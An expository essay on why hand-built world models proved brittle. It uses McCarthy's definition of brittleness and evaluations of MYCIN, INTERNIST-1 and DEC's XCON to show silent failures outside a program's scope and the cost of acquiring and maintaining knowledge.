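# Why hand-built world models proved brittle: expert systems, Cyc and the frame problem

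## Hand-built world models and the meaning of "brittle"

A hand-built world model is an explicit description, written by people, of some part of the world: its objects, the actions that change them, what causes what, and when. A computer program draws conclusions from the description. Much of artificial intelligence research from the late 1950s to the 1990s went into building such models. Some were expert systems, which apply the rules of human experts to one narrow field. MYCIN, for example, was built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections. The most ambitious model was Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write down everyday knowledge in general. Many of these programs worked well on the problems their builders had in mind but tended to fail on others, so researchers came to call them brittle.

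"Brittle" usually just means "breaks easily". In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave it a narrower meaning that distinguishes one kind of failure from several others that look like it.

### The parts of a model

Suppose the builders of a household robot want it to deal with cups, tables and spills. They might begin with these sentences:

- Cup 1 is on the table, and it contains coffee.
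- If a cup tips over and contains a liquid, the liquid spills onto whatever the cup was standing on.
- If liquid spills onto a surface, the surface is wet.
- If a surface is wet, the robot should wipe it with a cloth.

Together these facts and rules form the robot's *knowledge base*. A separate program, the *inference engine*, draws conclusions from them. When a sensor reports that cup 1 has tipped over, the engine matches the report against the first rule and adds a new fact, that coffee has spilled onto the table. The new fact triggers the next rule, and so on down to the cloth. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, call this forward chaining. The engine can also chain backward, starting from a question such as whether the table is wet. It finds a rule that would settle the question and works back to something it can look up or ask about, such as whether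 any cup has tipped over. MYCIN mostly worked backward, so its sessions consisted largely of questions to the physician. The logic is the same in both directions, but a backward-chaining program requests data instead of waiting for them.

The robot's *ontology* is the list of kinds of things its knowledge base can represent, and how they are related. McCarthy's test is to ask what the program's variables can stand for, because the program can have information only about those things. Here they can stand for cups, tables, liquids and cloths, but not electrical sockets. If the coffee runs off the table into an extension lead, the robot will fetch its cloth and start wiping, as its rules direct. Adding sockets to the list would help here, but no list is complete. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) point out in *What is a Knowledge Representation?* that the only completely accurate representation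 of an object is the object itself, so choosing an ontology also means choosing what to ignore.

Everyday rules have exceptions, so the builders need *defaults* to handle them. A default is a conclusion that the program draws if it has no information against it, and withdraws if it later gets such information. The robot might assume that a cup is clean unless there is a report to the contrary. Ordinary deductive logic can't do this because it is monotonic, which means that any conclusion entailed by a set of premises is still entailed when more premises are added. People reason differently. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, a part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy gives the example of someone who has a car and is therefore a good person to ask for a ride. Learning that the car is in for repair cancels that conclusion, although it contradicts nothing said before. Learning that the car will be ready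 in half an hour restores it.

A cruder device is the closed-world assumption, under which the program treats as false whatever it cannot find or derive. This saves a lot of writing, since nobody has to record that camels do not fly. But when the knowledge base has a gap, the program treats the missing fact as false. If nobody has recorded the second cup under the table, the robot will answer no when asked whether there is one.

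### Why people expected dependable behaviour

A program can contain knowledge that isn't stated anywhere in it. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives the example of a payroll program, which embodies knowledge of taxes and accounting. In a conventional program that knowledge is "compiled out", meaning that the programmer has decided in advance what it will be used for, in this case turning hours and salaries into payslips. If an employee wants to know how two more deductions would change their tax bill, somebody has to recode the program. A payroll program with the tax rules in a knowledge base could answer, because the rules are available for any purpose the inference engine can handle. Knowledge is "explicit" to the degree that it is available in this way. McCarthy thought that even the if-then rules of expert systems fell short of this. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another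 part of the lecture, he uses the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why the dog barked when an intruder stepped on the gravel. An if-then rule typically captures only one of these uses.

"Hand-specified" means that people chose the terms and wrote the sentences. A neural network, by contrast, acquires whatever model of the world it has through training and stores it in numerical weights.

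From the beginning, such models were attractive because people could read, check and correct them. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, written in 1958, proposed an "advice taker" whose behaviour users could improve by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how the program worked inside. Declarative sentences suit this because their meaning depends little on their order, so an instructor can add afterthoughts. The builders of expert systems turned the idea into an engineering rule. In *Expert Systems*, a chapter on possible uses in space stations, Buchanan advises keeping specialised knowledge separate from the methods that reason with it, and keeping the pieces of knowledge as independent of one another as possible. A medical team can then revise what the program has on penicillin without changing what it has on other drugs, and can retrieve exactly the rules that produced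 a given piece of advice. By the mid-1980s this was part of the definition of a knowledge-based system, and the slides of *Knowledge Based Systems Concepts Techniques Examples* (1985) list "transparent" and "flexible" among the defining properties.

The case has changed little since. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Marcus argue that even a long chain of reasoning from explicit knowledge can be trustworthy, because an auditor can follow every step and trace each piece of knowledge to its source. This is a real advantage over a system that gives only its answer. But an audit is much better at catching false sentences than missing ones. An inspector could approve every line of the robot's knowledge base and never think of the extension lead. Sound inference doesn't help either, since, as Davis and colleagues observe, it guarantees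 only that the inference did not cause the error.

### McCarthy's two conditions

The *scope* of a model is the range of situations its builders had in mind when they wrote it. McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond that scope and "usually don't recognize their own limitations". When a situation falls outside its scope, a brittle program carries on without warning the user.

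A model is often hard to extend because of a choice that looked harmless at the time. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. To solve it, a programmer can describe each stage of the crossing with a triple giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, beginning with (3, 3, 1). But if there is one oar on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person and two oars to carry two, the triple has no place for the oars and the programmer has to start again. *A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy's later glossary of the field, contrasts this with descriptions that leave the set of objects open, where the oars can be added in a few more sentences. The triple lacks what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. The household robot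 has some of it, since "Coffee stains wood" can be added as one more sentence. But its rules describe one event at a time, so to allow for a second cup tipping over while the robot is away fetching the cloth, the builders would have to rework how all the rules treat time. In 1984 McCarthy counted a convenient way of describing simultaneous events among the major unsolved problems of AI.

Expert systems can fail without warning because a rule states what follows when its conditions hold, but seldom states the circumstances in which its author would no longer vouch for it. Bobrow and colleagues noticed that the most practical expert systems, those sharply focused on one task, often contain explicit knowledge with no statement of its limits. Those limits may be described in the manual, and a sensible user may notice them. McCarthy granted that MYCIN did reasonably well with a user who had common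 sense and understood the program's limits. The harm from a silent failure therefore depends partly on who is reading the output.

Several other faults can be mistaken for brittleness. If the builders wrote that tea never stains, and it does, the robot has an ordinary error inside its scope. Routine testing will probably expose it, and changing one sentence repairs it. A program that replies that it lacks the information to answer is incomplete, but the user has been warned. Slowness is another separate fault. Lenat and Marcus report that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its logic is rich enough to express anything one can say in English, and Bobrow and colleagues judged programs that reason from first principles too slow for large applications on the computers of 1986. A faster machine helps with slowness but not with the extension lead. Slowness can still lead to brittleness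 indirectly, because builders who settle for a poorer logic to gain speed also restrict what anyone can add later.

A calculator clearly meets the first condition of the definition, since nobody could easily extend it to write poems. But it is narrow without being brittle, because it has no key for requesting a poem and will never display something that a user might mistake for one. Its subject also gives it an advantage. Davis and colleagues note that a computer can represent mathematical objects with perfect fidelity, which it cannot do for cups or trains.

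A timetable program is brittle in the full sense during a rail strike. When a passenger asks for the next train, it lists the 8:14 as usual, even though that train isn't running. Every entry in its knowledge base matches the published timetable, but the program has no concept of staff, or of the difference between a scheduled train and a running one. Although the operator can delete the day's trains by hand, the program has no terms for describing a strike that stops some lines, brings in replacement buses and ends at noon.

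The hardest case is a program that answers "unknown" whenever it can prove neither a statement nor its opposite. For Lenat and Marcus, trustworthy AI must distinguish failing to conclude P from concluding that P is false. A program that does this is better than one that relies on the closed-world assumption, and it is not brittle on the questions where it answers "unknown", however hard it may be to extend. But it can report only the gaps that its builders gave it the vocabulary to express. It can answer "unknown" when someone asks whether the cup is cracked, and a moment later conclude that the table is ready for wiping, because all the conditions of its rule hold and none of them concerns electricity.

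### The assumption under examination

All of this bears on the assumption that a hand-specified model of objects, causation and time yields dependable behaviour. "Dependable" can fairly be read to mean that the program is nearly always right in the situations where people rely on it, and gives some sign when it is not equipped to answer. It cannot mean infallible. Buchanan remarks that specialists in every field outside pure logic work with imperfect methods, and that it would be unreasonable to hold programs to a higher standard.

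The weak form of the assumption is that the model yields dependable behaviour within a fixed scope. The strong form is that it also does so in the open world, where nobody has settled beforehand what may turn up. McCarthy made the same distinction between bounded and common-sense situations. In a bounded situation, a person decides which phenomena count before the theory exists, as astronomers do when they compute a comet's orbit from gravity alone and ignore the gas escaping from it. In a common-sense situation, there is no prior limit on which facts may be relevant. McCarthy thought most AI formalisms worked only in bounded situations, and that reaching human-level ability required working in common-sense ones.

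Both forms have defenders today. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, defend the weak form. In their method, people declare the rules of a small world, such as a hospital queue or a software team's backlog, and a language model writes those rules as a program. The program must run without breaking conditions that people have also declared. On three test worlds with known correct behaviour, the resulting programs got every step right in all 24 runs of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one mistake in every run. A predictor with an error rate of ε per step stays exact over t steps with a probability of about (1 − ε)^t, so even a 5 percent error rate leaves only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error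 comes from specification and perception, meaning that the declared rules may be false or the program may start from the wrong facts. The checks cannot establish whether the declared rules are true. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, they all passed the checks, but none was fully correct.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, needs something close to the strong form. Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. Passing 120 tests gives almost no evidence that it will get the next pair of numbers right. People trust real calculators because a simple theory of how they work covers every pair. Worden thinks large neural networks are like the table, and would therefore enclose them in a guardrail containing a world model, built with symbolic AI or established software engineering so that engineers can prove things about it.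 Because the harm an AI system does may be social as well as physical, the model must also cover people's minds and interactions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata* (2025) similarly proposes a rule-based reasoner called s(CASP) as a source of reliable and explainable common-sense reasoning. The alternative, learned world models, also falls short, since *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) counts getting verifiable predictions from them as an open engineering problem.

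Worden's argument is persuasive about multiplication, where the theory is short and the subject is closed, but less persuasive about the social world. Another of Worden's examples is the steam locomotive, whose safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the engine almost never leaves its rails. The rails keep the locomotive within the scope of the theory, which makes it an example of the weak form, but nothing comparable keeps a conversation or a household within the scope of a knowledge base.

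Davis and colleagues argue that every model of the natural world leaves something out, so any program that reasons long enough and broadly enough about that world will eventually be wrong. This is true and seems to refute the strong form, but it applies equally to neural networks and people, so it is not an objection to hand-built models in particular. Such an objection would have to show that hand-built models go wrong more often than the alternatives, with less warning, or in ways that take more work to repair.

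McCarthy's two conditions determine whether builders can get from the weak form to the strong one. If a model were easy to extend and gave a warning whenever a situation fell outside it, its builders could begin with cups and tables and widen the scope one gap at a time. Without the warnings, they learn of a gap only after something has gone wrong. If the model is hard to extend, knowing about the gap may not help them much, since closing it can mean starting again, as it did with the oars.

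## Expert systems inside and outside their scope

Expert systems offer a direct test of the weak form of the assumption, that a hand-built model behaves dependably within a fixed scope. Researchers compared several medical expert systems with physicians and published the scores. MYCIN is the most useful case because good accounts exist of how it behaved within its field and just outside it. Its narrow field was choosing antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism.

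### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) describes three programs that share one knowledge base. The consultation program questions the physician and recommends a treatment, the explanation program justifies the recommendation, and specialists use the knowledge-acquisition program to update the rules. A rule of the kind MYCIN used, put into plain English, looks like this:

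- If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular dye), is round, and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

A consultation works backward from the goal of finding out whether the patient has an organism that needs treatment and, if so, choosing the drugs.

1. The goal depends on the identity of the organism, so the program collects all the rules that draw conclusions about identity.
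2. It takes one of them, such as the streptococcus rule, and checks the conditions in turn. If the result of the dye test isn't on record, the program looks for other rules that could supply it or asks the physician.
3. If all the conditions hold, the program records the conclusion with a number for its strength. If one of them fails, it drops the rule.
4. It then tries the next rule about identity, even if it already has a good candidate, because another rule may add support or take some away. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, call this exhaustive backward chaining.
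5. When no rules remain, it picks drugs that cover the likeliest organisms and checks them against such things as the patient's allergies.

The number attached to each conclusion is a certainty factor. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Shortliffe and Buchanan devised the method for MYCIN in the mid-1970s, and it became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. A certainty factor runs from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (certainly true). It records a specialist's judgement of how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, and is not a probability.

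Suppose the physician is sure about the dye and the shape, but only 0.8 sure about the chains. Conditions joined by "and" are as certain as the weakest of them, so the premise as a whole holds at 0.8. The rule has a strength of 0.7, which gives the conclusion 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Now suppose a different rule, perhaps one about the site of the infection, supports streptococcus at 0.4. The program combines the two as follows:

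0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736

The streptococcus rule leaves the conclusion 0.44 short of full certainty, and the rule about the site closes four tenths of that gap. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1.

The formula treats every rule as independent evidence. If both rules respond to the same fact, the total should stay at about 0.56, but the program still computes 0.736. The numbers also become hard to manage as a knowledge base grows. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes builders who used the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly outweigh another, and argues that this stops working once dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

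A factor of 0.736 measures how strongly MYCIN's rules favour streptococcus, given the physician's answers. The calculation has no term for whether this patient falls within the scope of those rules.

### Scores within the field

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on meningitis. An earlier test on blood infections had gone well, but it was hard to interpret because it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. For the new test, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a summary of each case. The human prescribers could consult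 any book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN was also one of five prescribers whose choices never failed to cover the organism that turned out to be responsible.

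These are good results, but they don't establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, who was only two ratings behind. Most judges accepted MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the hospital's own doctors. The judges were so divided that nobody could have come close to 100 percent, so MYCIN's 65 percent doesn't mean that a third of its advice was bad. In one of the three cases where it didn't win a majority, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, while the other four wanted a second drug as well.

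Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance partly to its thoroughness. Once MYCIN has rules for a rare disease, it always checks for it, and it takes account of small clues, such as the week of headaches that pointed to tuberculosis in one patient. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's doctors had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. But all ten patients had infectious meningitis, and people had already sorted the cases, examined the patients and summarised the findings for MYCIN.

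INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, had a much wider scope, all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of over 500 disease profiles, each listing the findings that can occur with the disease. Every finding in a profile has two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. The program gives a disease points for each of the patient's findings that the disease explains. It subtracts points for findings the disease leaves unexplained and for expected findings that the patient doesn't have.

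Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in 1969. They compared it with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who had discussed the cases in print. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, stated tentatively | 8 | 5 | 6 |
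| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong disease, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease, stated tentatively | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, close to the clinicians' 28 but well short of the discussants' 35. It named slightly fewer wrong diseases than either group. Miller and colleagues nevertheless judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

Several of its errors involved things that the model could not express. The knowledge base contained no anatomy, so the program could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. It also had no representation of time. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain moves from the navel to the lower right of the abdomen within hours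 and fever follows. A patient with Crohn's disease may have the same symptoms in another order over a much longer period. INTERNIST-1 could record the difference only by marking the abdominal pain as "acute" or "chronic". The program also double-counted evidence, a problem that affects certainty factors too. A raised level of the pigment bilirubin in the blood usually shows up in the urine as well, but the program scored the two findings separately, which tilted it towards the most common explanation.

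All these errors occurred on cases that the program was equipped to handle. Miller and colleagues went through 42 case records and rejected 23 because each had at least one major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base. They estimated that the knowledge base included 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are included is about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. Rejecting the 23 cases was reasonable in a test of diagnostic reasoning, since the program cannot name a disease for which it has no profile. But a hospital has to treat all 42 patients, and INTERNIST-1 could not have found every major diagnosis in more than 19 of them, however well it reasoned.

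Twelve years later, *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared four commercial programs for internal medicine, including QMR, a successor to INTERNIST-1 that kept its knowledge base. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients, and each program returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case. The programs' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 for correct diagnoses, and their mean scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 for relevant diagnoses. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, but each also suggested about two per case that the experts had overlooked and then judged relevant. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest.

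These results give qualified support to the weak form of the assumption, that a narrow scope makes a hand-built model more dependable. MYCIN was about as good as specialists at one task in one disease, while the programs that covered all of internal medicine were useful mainly as a source of suggestions. However, the three studies used different tasks and scoring, so their percentages are not comparable.

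### A patient with cholera

McCarthy's lecture describes a case outside MYCIN's scope. He reports that if a user tells the program a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

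The omission follows from MYCIN's ontology, which includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. None of the program's variables stands for a patient, although many of its questions are about one. MYCIN also does not predict what a treatment will do. McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge* that the doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the rules contain only the resulting recommendation for each set of findings. That was adequate for the infections the doctors had in mind. A cholera patient, however, goes on losing fluid while the drug works, and a rule that leads straight from bacterium to drug does not account for this.

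MYCIN gave the wrong advice here, and it gave no sign that the case lay outside its field. These failures can occur separately. INTERNIST-1's diagnosis of liver cancer was wrong even though the patient was well within its scope. In contrast, when a user enters a bacterium that MYCIN has no record of, the program displays "unrecognized response". This happens with the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. The message doesn't help the patient, but the physician at least knows to look elsewhere.

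MYCIN could therefore detect a term missing from its vocabulary, but not whether a case was outside its scope. It gave no warning in the cholera case because the cholera bacterium was on its list of organisms.

The two failures also need different repairs. A specialist could improve MYCIN's advice on cholera by adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids, but that rule would not help the program recognise other diseases for which an antibiotic is only part of the treatment.

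### A car with measles

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a vivid example of a missing warning in 1987. If a skin-disease program were given the details of a rusty old car with a spotty, reddish body, they wrote, it "might decide" that the car had measles. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in a paper on Cyc called *Common Sense Reasoning*, expand this into a dialogue about a 1969 Chevrolet and credit it to a 1990 work by Lenat and Guha. The program asks whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere. The user answers yes, reddish-brown and no, and the program diagnoses measles. In a talk from the mid-1980s, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat said that MYCIN, if asked to treat a broken bicycle, would reply with the kind of meningitis the bicycle was most likely to have.

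None of these versions names the skin-disease program or gives a date for any run, and the 1987 wording is hypothetical. The story is an illustration, not a record of a real run, as the puns on "body" and "trunk" also suggest. The bicycle story involves a real program, MYCIN, but MYCIN first prompts for the patient's name, sex and age, so the bicycle's owner would have to make up a patient before getting a diagnosis. Neither story is evidence of how often expert systems made such mistakes, but both accurately illustrate how a rule works.

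### Why the rules gave no warning

A rule tests only the conditions its author wrote down. Someone writing a rule about measles has no reason to add "if the patient is a living human being", because that has been true of every patient they have seen. MYCIN's on-screen instructions did describe its scope to the physician, but its rules did not test for it. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, the instructions say it is "understood" that the user has a patient who may have an infection.

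Lenat's talk gives an example of a rule for medical interviews, which states that if the doctor asks whether a patient has X and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X. The rule fails when somebody lies about a family history of insanity, so the maintainers have to add an exception for subjects on which patients may lie. The exception has nothing to do with medicine, which is one reason the medical expert didn't mention it. In Lenat's account, an expert system only moves symbols around according to rules, without any understanding of doctors, patients or diseases. It matches "reddish spots" with "reddish spots" whether the spots are on a child or a car.

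Backward chaining adds to the problem because the program asks only for facts that some rule requires. If no rule mentions fluid loss, the program never asks about it. A physician who sees that the patient is severely dehydrated cannot tell MYCIN, which accepts only single words and standard phrases in reply to its own questions. Certainty factors don't help either, because the measles rule gets as much support from a car owner who is sure that the car's spots are reddish-brown as from a parent who is sure that a child's are.

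INTERNIST-1 used scores instead of chains of rules, but its method had the same weakness. When several diseases could explain the same findings, the program chose the one with the highest score once it led the nearest competitor by at least 90 points. Only the gap mattered, so a disease with 20 points was chosen over one with −80, just as a disease with 400 was chosen over one with 300. If the true disease was missing from the knowledge base, a poor match could therefore win because everything else matched even worse. When no disease had a sufficient lead, the program reported that it couldn't decide, but this meant that the scores were too close, not that the right disease might be missing. The best hint of a missing disease was a separate list of the findings that the leading diagnosis didn't explain. In the sample session that Miller and colleagues printed, this list had 15 findings at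 the start. A physician might well take a long list as a reason for doubt.

The builders could have written rules to check the scope. If MYCIN had refused every infection outside the blood and the meninges (the membranes around the brain), it would have refused the cholera patient. One question about species would have ruled out the Chevrolet. If-then rules allow such checks, so the format doesn't make silent failure inevitable. But it doesn't require them, and a program runs just as smoothly without them. Each check also covers only the kind of problem that somebody foresaw. A patient who had a blood infection but was also bleeding to death would pass both of these. Panton and colleagues describe a loan program that approves an applicant who is 18 years old and reports 20 years in the same job. Comparing the two numbers would catch this, but only if someone had thought to include that check.

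Lenat and Feigenbaum describe an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence that ends in a sheer drop. Human experts have limits too, but their plateau is broader and slopes more gently at the edge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with the same manufacturer's other products, and finally on switching the thing off and on or hitting it. The engineer also knows that this is guesswork. An expert system has no weaker, more general knowledge to fall back on. It can answer only when its rules match the problem, and an answer outside its scope looks the same as any other.

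### What the physician contributed

Despite the cholera case, McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well when its user had common sense and knew the program's limits. He expected a physician in this case to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be right to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some were in favour if there was a way to keep the knowledge base current, which would itself be costly. Others thought the program was nowhere near ready, because it couldn't recognise cases outside its scope. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding users as idiots.

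In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member argued that the patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply it, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN also needed any.

This defence is fair when the omission is obvious, since any doctor would notice that a cholera patient was getting no fluids. It is weaker when the omission is subtle, because the users who gain most from an expert system know least about its subject. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for physicians with limited experience of particular infections, and such a physician might not notice that a plausible prescription was wrong for a rare organism.

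It also depends entirely on the physician being there. In all these studies, people first recognised that the patient had the kind of problem the program was built for, then translated what they saw into its vocabulary, which in INTERNIST-1's case had some 3,550 terms. In ordinary use, a physician would also have judged the result and added whatever was missing. If a hospital connected MYCIN directly to the laboratory's computer and a drug pump, the program would still choose the same antibiotics for Yu's ten meningitis patients, because its rules would be unchanged. But it would give the cholera patient tetracycline, and no physician would be there to add fluids.

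The dependable behaviour that Yu and colleagues measured was therefore partly due to the people around MYCIN. Without them, something else has to keep unsuitable cases away from the rules. In chess, the rules of the game do this, because a position can contain only chess pieces, and McCarthy observed that chess programs manage without common sense. A hospital ward has no such safeguard, so the program would have to recognise unsuitable cases itself. That would require knowledge from outside its field, such as that people die without water and that cars don't catch diseases. Lenat's remedy was to supply this knowledge in bulk through Cyc, but people would have to write it down piece by piece, much as they had written MYCIN's rules.

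## Why knowledge was slow to enter and costly to maintain

The *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck* is the slowness and cost of moving knowledge from people into a knowledge base. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of expert systems, drew attention to it around 1980. An inference engine could be reused across fields, but for each field, individual programmers had to draw out rules of thumb from individual experts, one at a time. Feigenbaum compared this to a cottage industry and thought a more automatic method would have to replace it.

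Feigenbaum was concerned with getting knowledge into the system, but companies that used expert systems daily found that keeping that knowledge correct could cost even more. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of expert systems at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, Polit lists maintenance as the last of five steps in building a system, and probably the most expensive.

### Building a rule base

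A *knowledge engineer* turns an expert's knowledge into rules. Suppose an engineer is writing rules for packing computer parts into cabinets, with the help of an experienced technician.

1. The engineer interviews the technician, who says that a disk drive goes into the first cabinet with a free slot.
2. The engineer encodes this as a rule: if a drive has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the drive in that cabinet.
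3. They test the rule on old orders. In one of them, the program fills the first cabinet with drives and has nowhere to put the tape unit, which fits only in that cabinet. The technician says that of course the tape unit goes in first.
4. They look for the clash. The knowledge base already had a rule for tape units, and both rules applied at the same moment, but the inference engine happened to run the drive rule first.
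5. The engineer repairs the drive rule by adding the condition that no tape unit is still waiting for a place. Then they rerun all the old orders, because the repair may have spoiled some that used to come out right. If an order has a tape unit that will stand on the floor beside the cabinets, for example, the program may now wait forever to place the drives.

The steps seldom stay in this order. Polit notes that what the engineers learn from the expert can force them to redesign the program or redefine its task. Finding the clash can be especially slow, because the rule that produced the wrong answer may be sound but have run at the wrong time. According to the University of Calgary's *Advanced Information Systems*, it was hard to trace which of MYCIN's rules had caused an error. MYCIN's developers therefore added a second expert system, TEIRESIAS, with rules about MYCIN's rules, to explain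 decisions and help clinicians correct them.

Knowledge was slow to enter partly because experts can follow rules without noticing them. The technician had for years packed tape units first without thinking of it as a rule, and mentioned it only when the program got it wrong. People can collect this kind of knowledge only as fast as they find cases where the program fails without it.

Interactions between rules cause further delay, because a rule that works alone can still interfere with another. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 750 rules have about 281,000 pairs and 6,200 rules have about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but the engineer can't always tell which ones do.

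The system also needs new rules as the field changes. When the manufacturer brings out a new disk drive, somebody has to write rules for it that nobody could have stated the year before. Better interviews would bring out more of what the technician knows, and a more orderly rule language would limit interference between rules, but neither would help with a new product.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

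Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as collections of parts that customers chose. Some orders lacked an essential part, and others combined parts that would not work together, so technical editors had to check orders before assembly. The checking held up production, and many attempts to automate it failed. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the expert system that he and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University built to do this checking. The system, first called R1 and later XCON, corrected and completed each order, then drew diagrams showing how the order's components, about 90 of them, fitted together. DEC's manufacturing organisation used it regularly from January 1980.

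XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it. Roughly a year later, when a DEC team could maintain it without Carnegie Mellon, it had about 1,000, and by the time Polit described it, it had 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half changing every year.

Changing half of 6,200 rules a year means changing 3,100, or about a dozen every working day. Over the same seven years, the rule base grew by fewer than 800 rules a year on average. Even if the 3,100 include new rules, most of the changes must have been to rules DEC already had. Soloway and colleagues say that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing a successor in it.

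XCON's maintainers needed special training. The first were mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, and none knew the language in which Carnegie Mellon had written the program. When DEC acquired XSEL, a related system that helped sales staff draw up orders, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. Polit describes the training programme DEC set up as a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so it took about a year to produce a qualified maintainer. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for any one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into modules in which different maintainers could specialise.

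DEC evidently thought the expense worthwhile. According to course notes from the University of Auckland, XCON cost many millions of dollars, but DEC estimated that it saved around $40 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million, and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. If the orders were spread evenly, that is about 12,000 a year, and the claimed savings come to between $2,000 and $3,500 an order. Savings of that size are believable for large computers. The Auckland notes describe installations by other makers that stood idle for weeks because nobody had ordered the right cables.

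XCON is therefore a success for the weak form of the assumption, but that form concerns a fixed scope, and XCON's scope was DEC's current product range, which changed constantly. If nobody had updated XCON for a year, it would still have configured the previous year's computers correctly. DEC was paying its maintainers to keep changing the scope to match the current products.

Other companies with similar products had the same problem. Wright and colleagues built a configuration program called PROSE for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as DEC's computers. The engineers had more trouble with the timing of the changes than with the amount, because salespeople have little use for a program that can't handle a new product on the day it goes on sale. They also couldn't work out all the rules from the equipment itself, because some came from marketing department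 decisions and others existed to keep manufacturing costs down.

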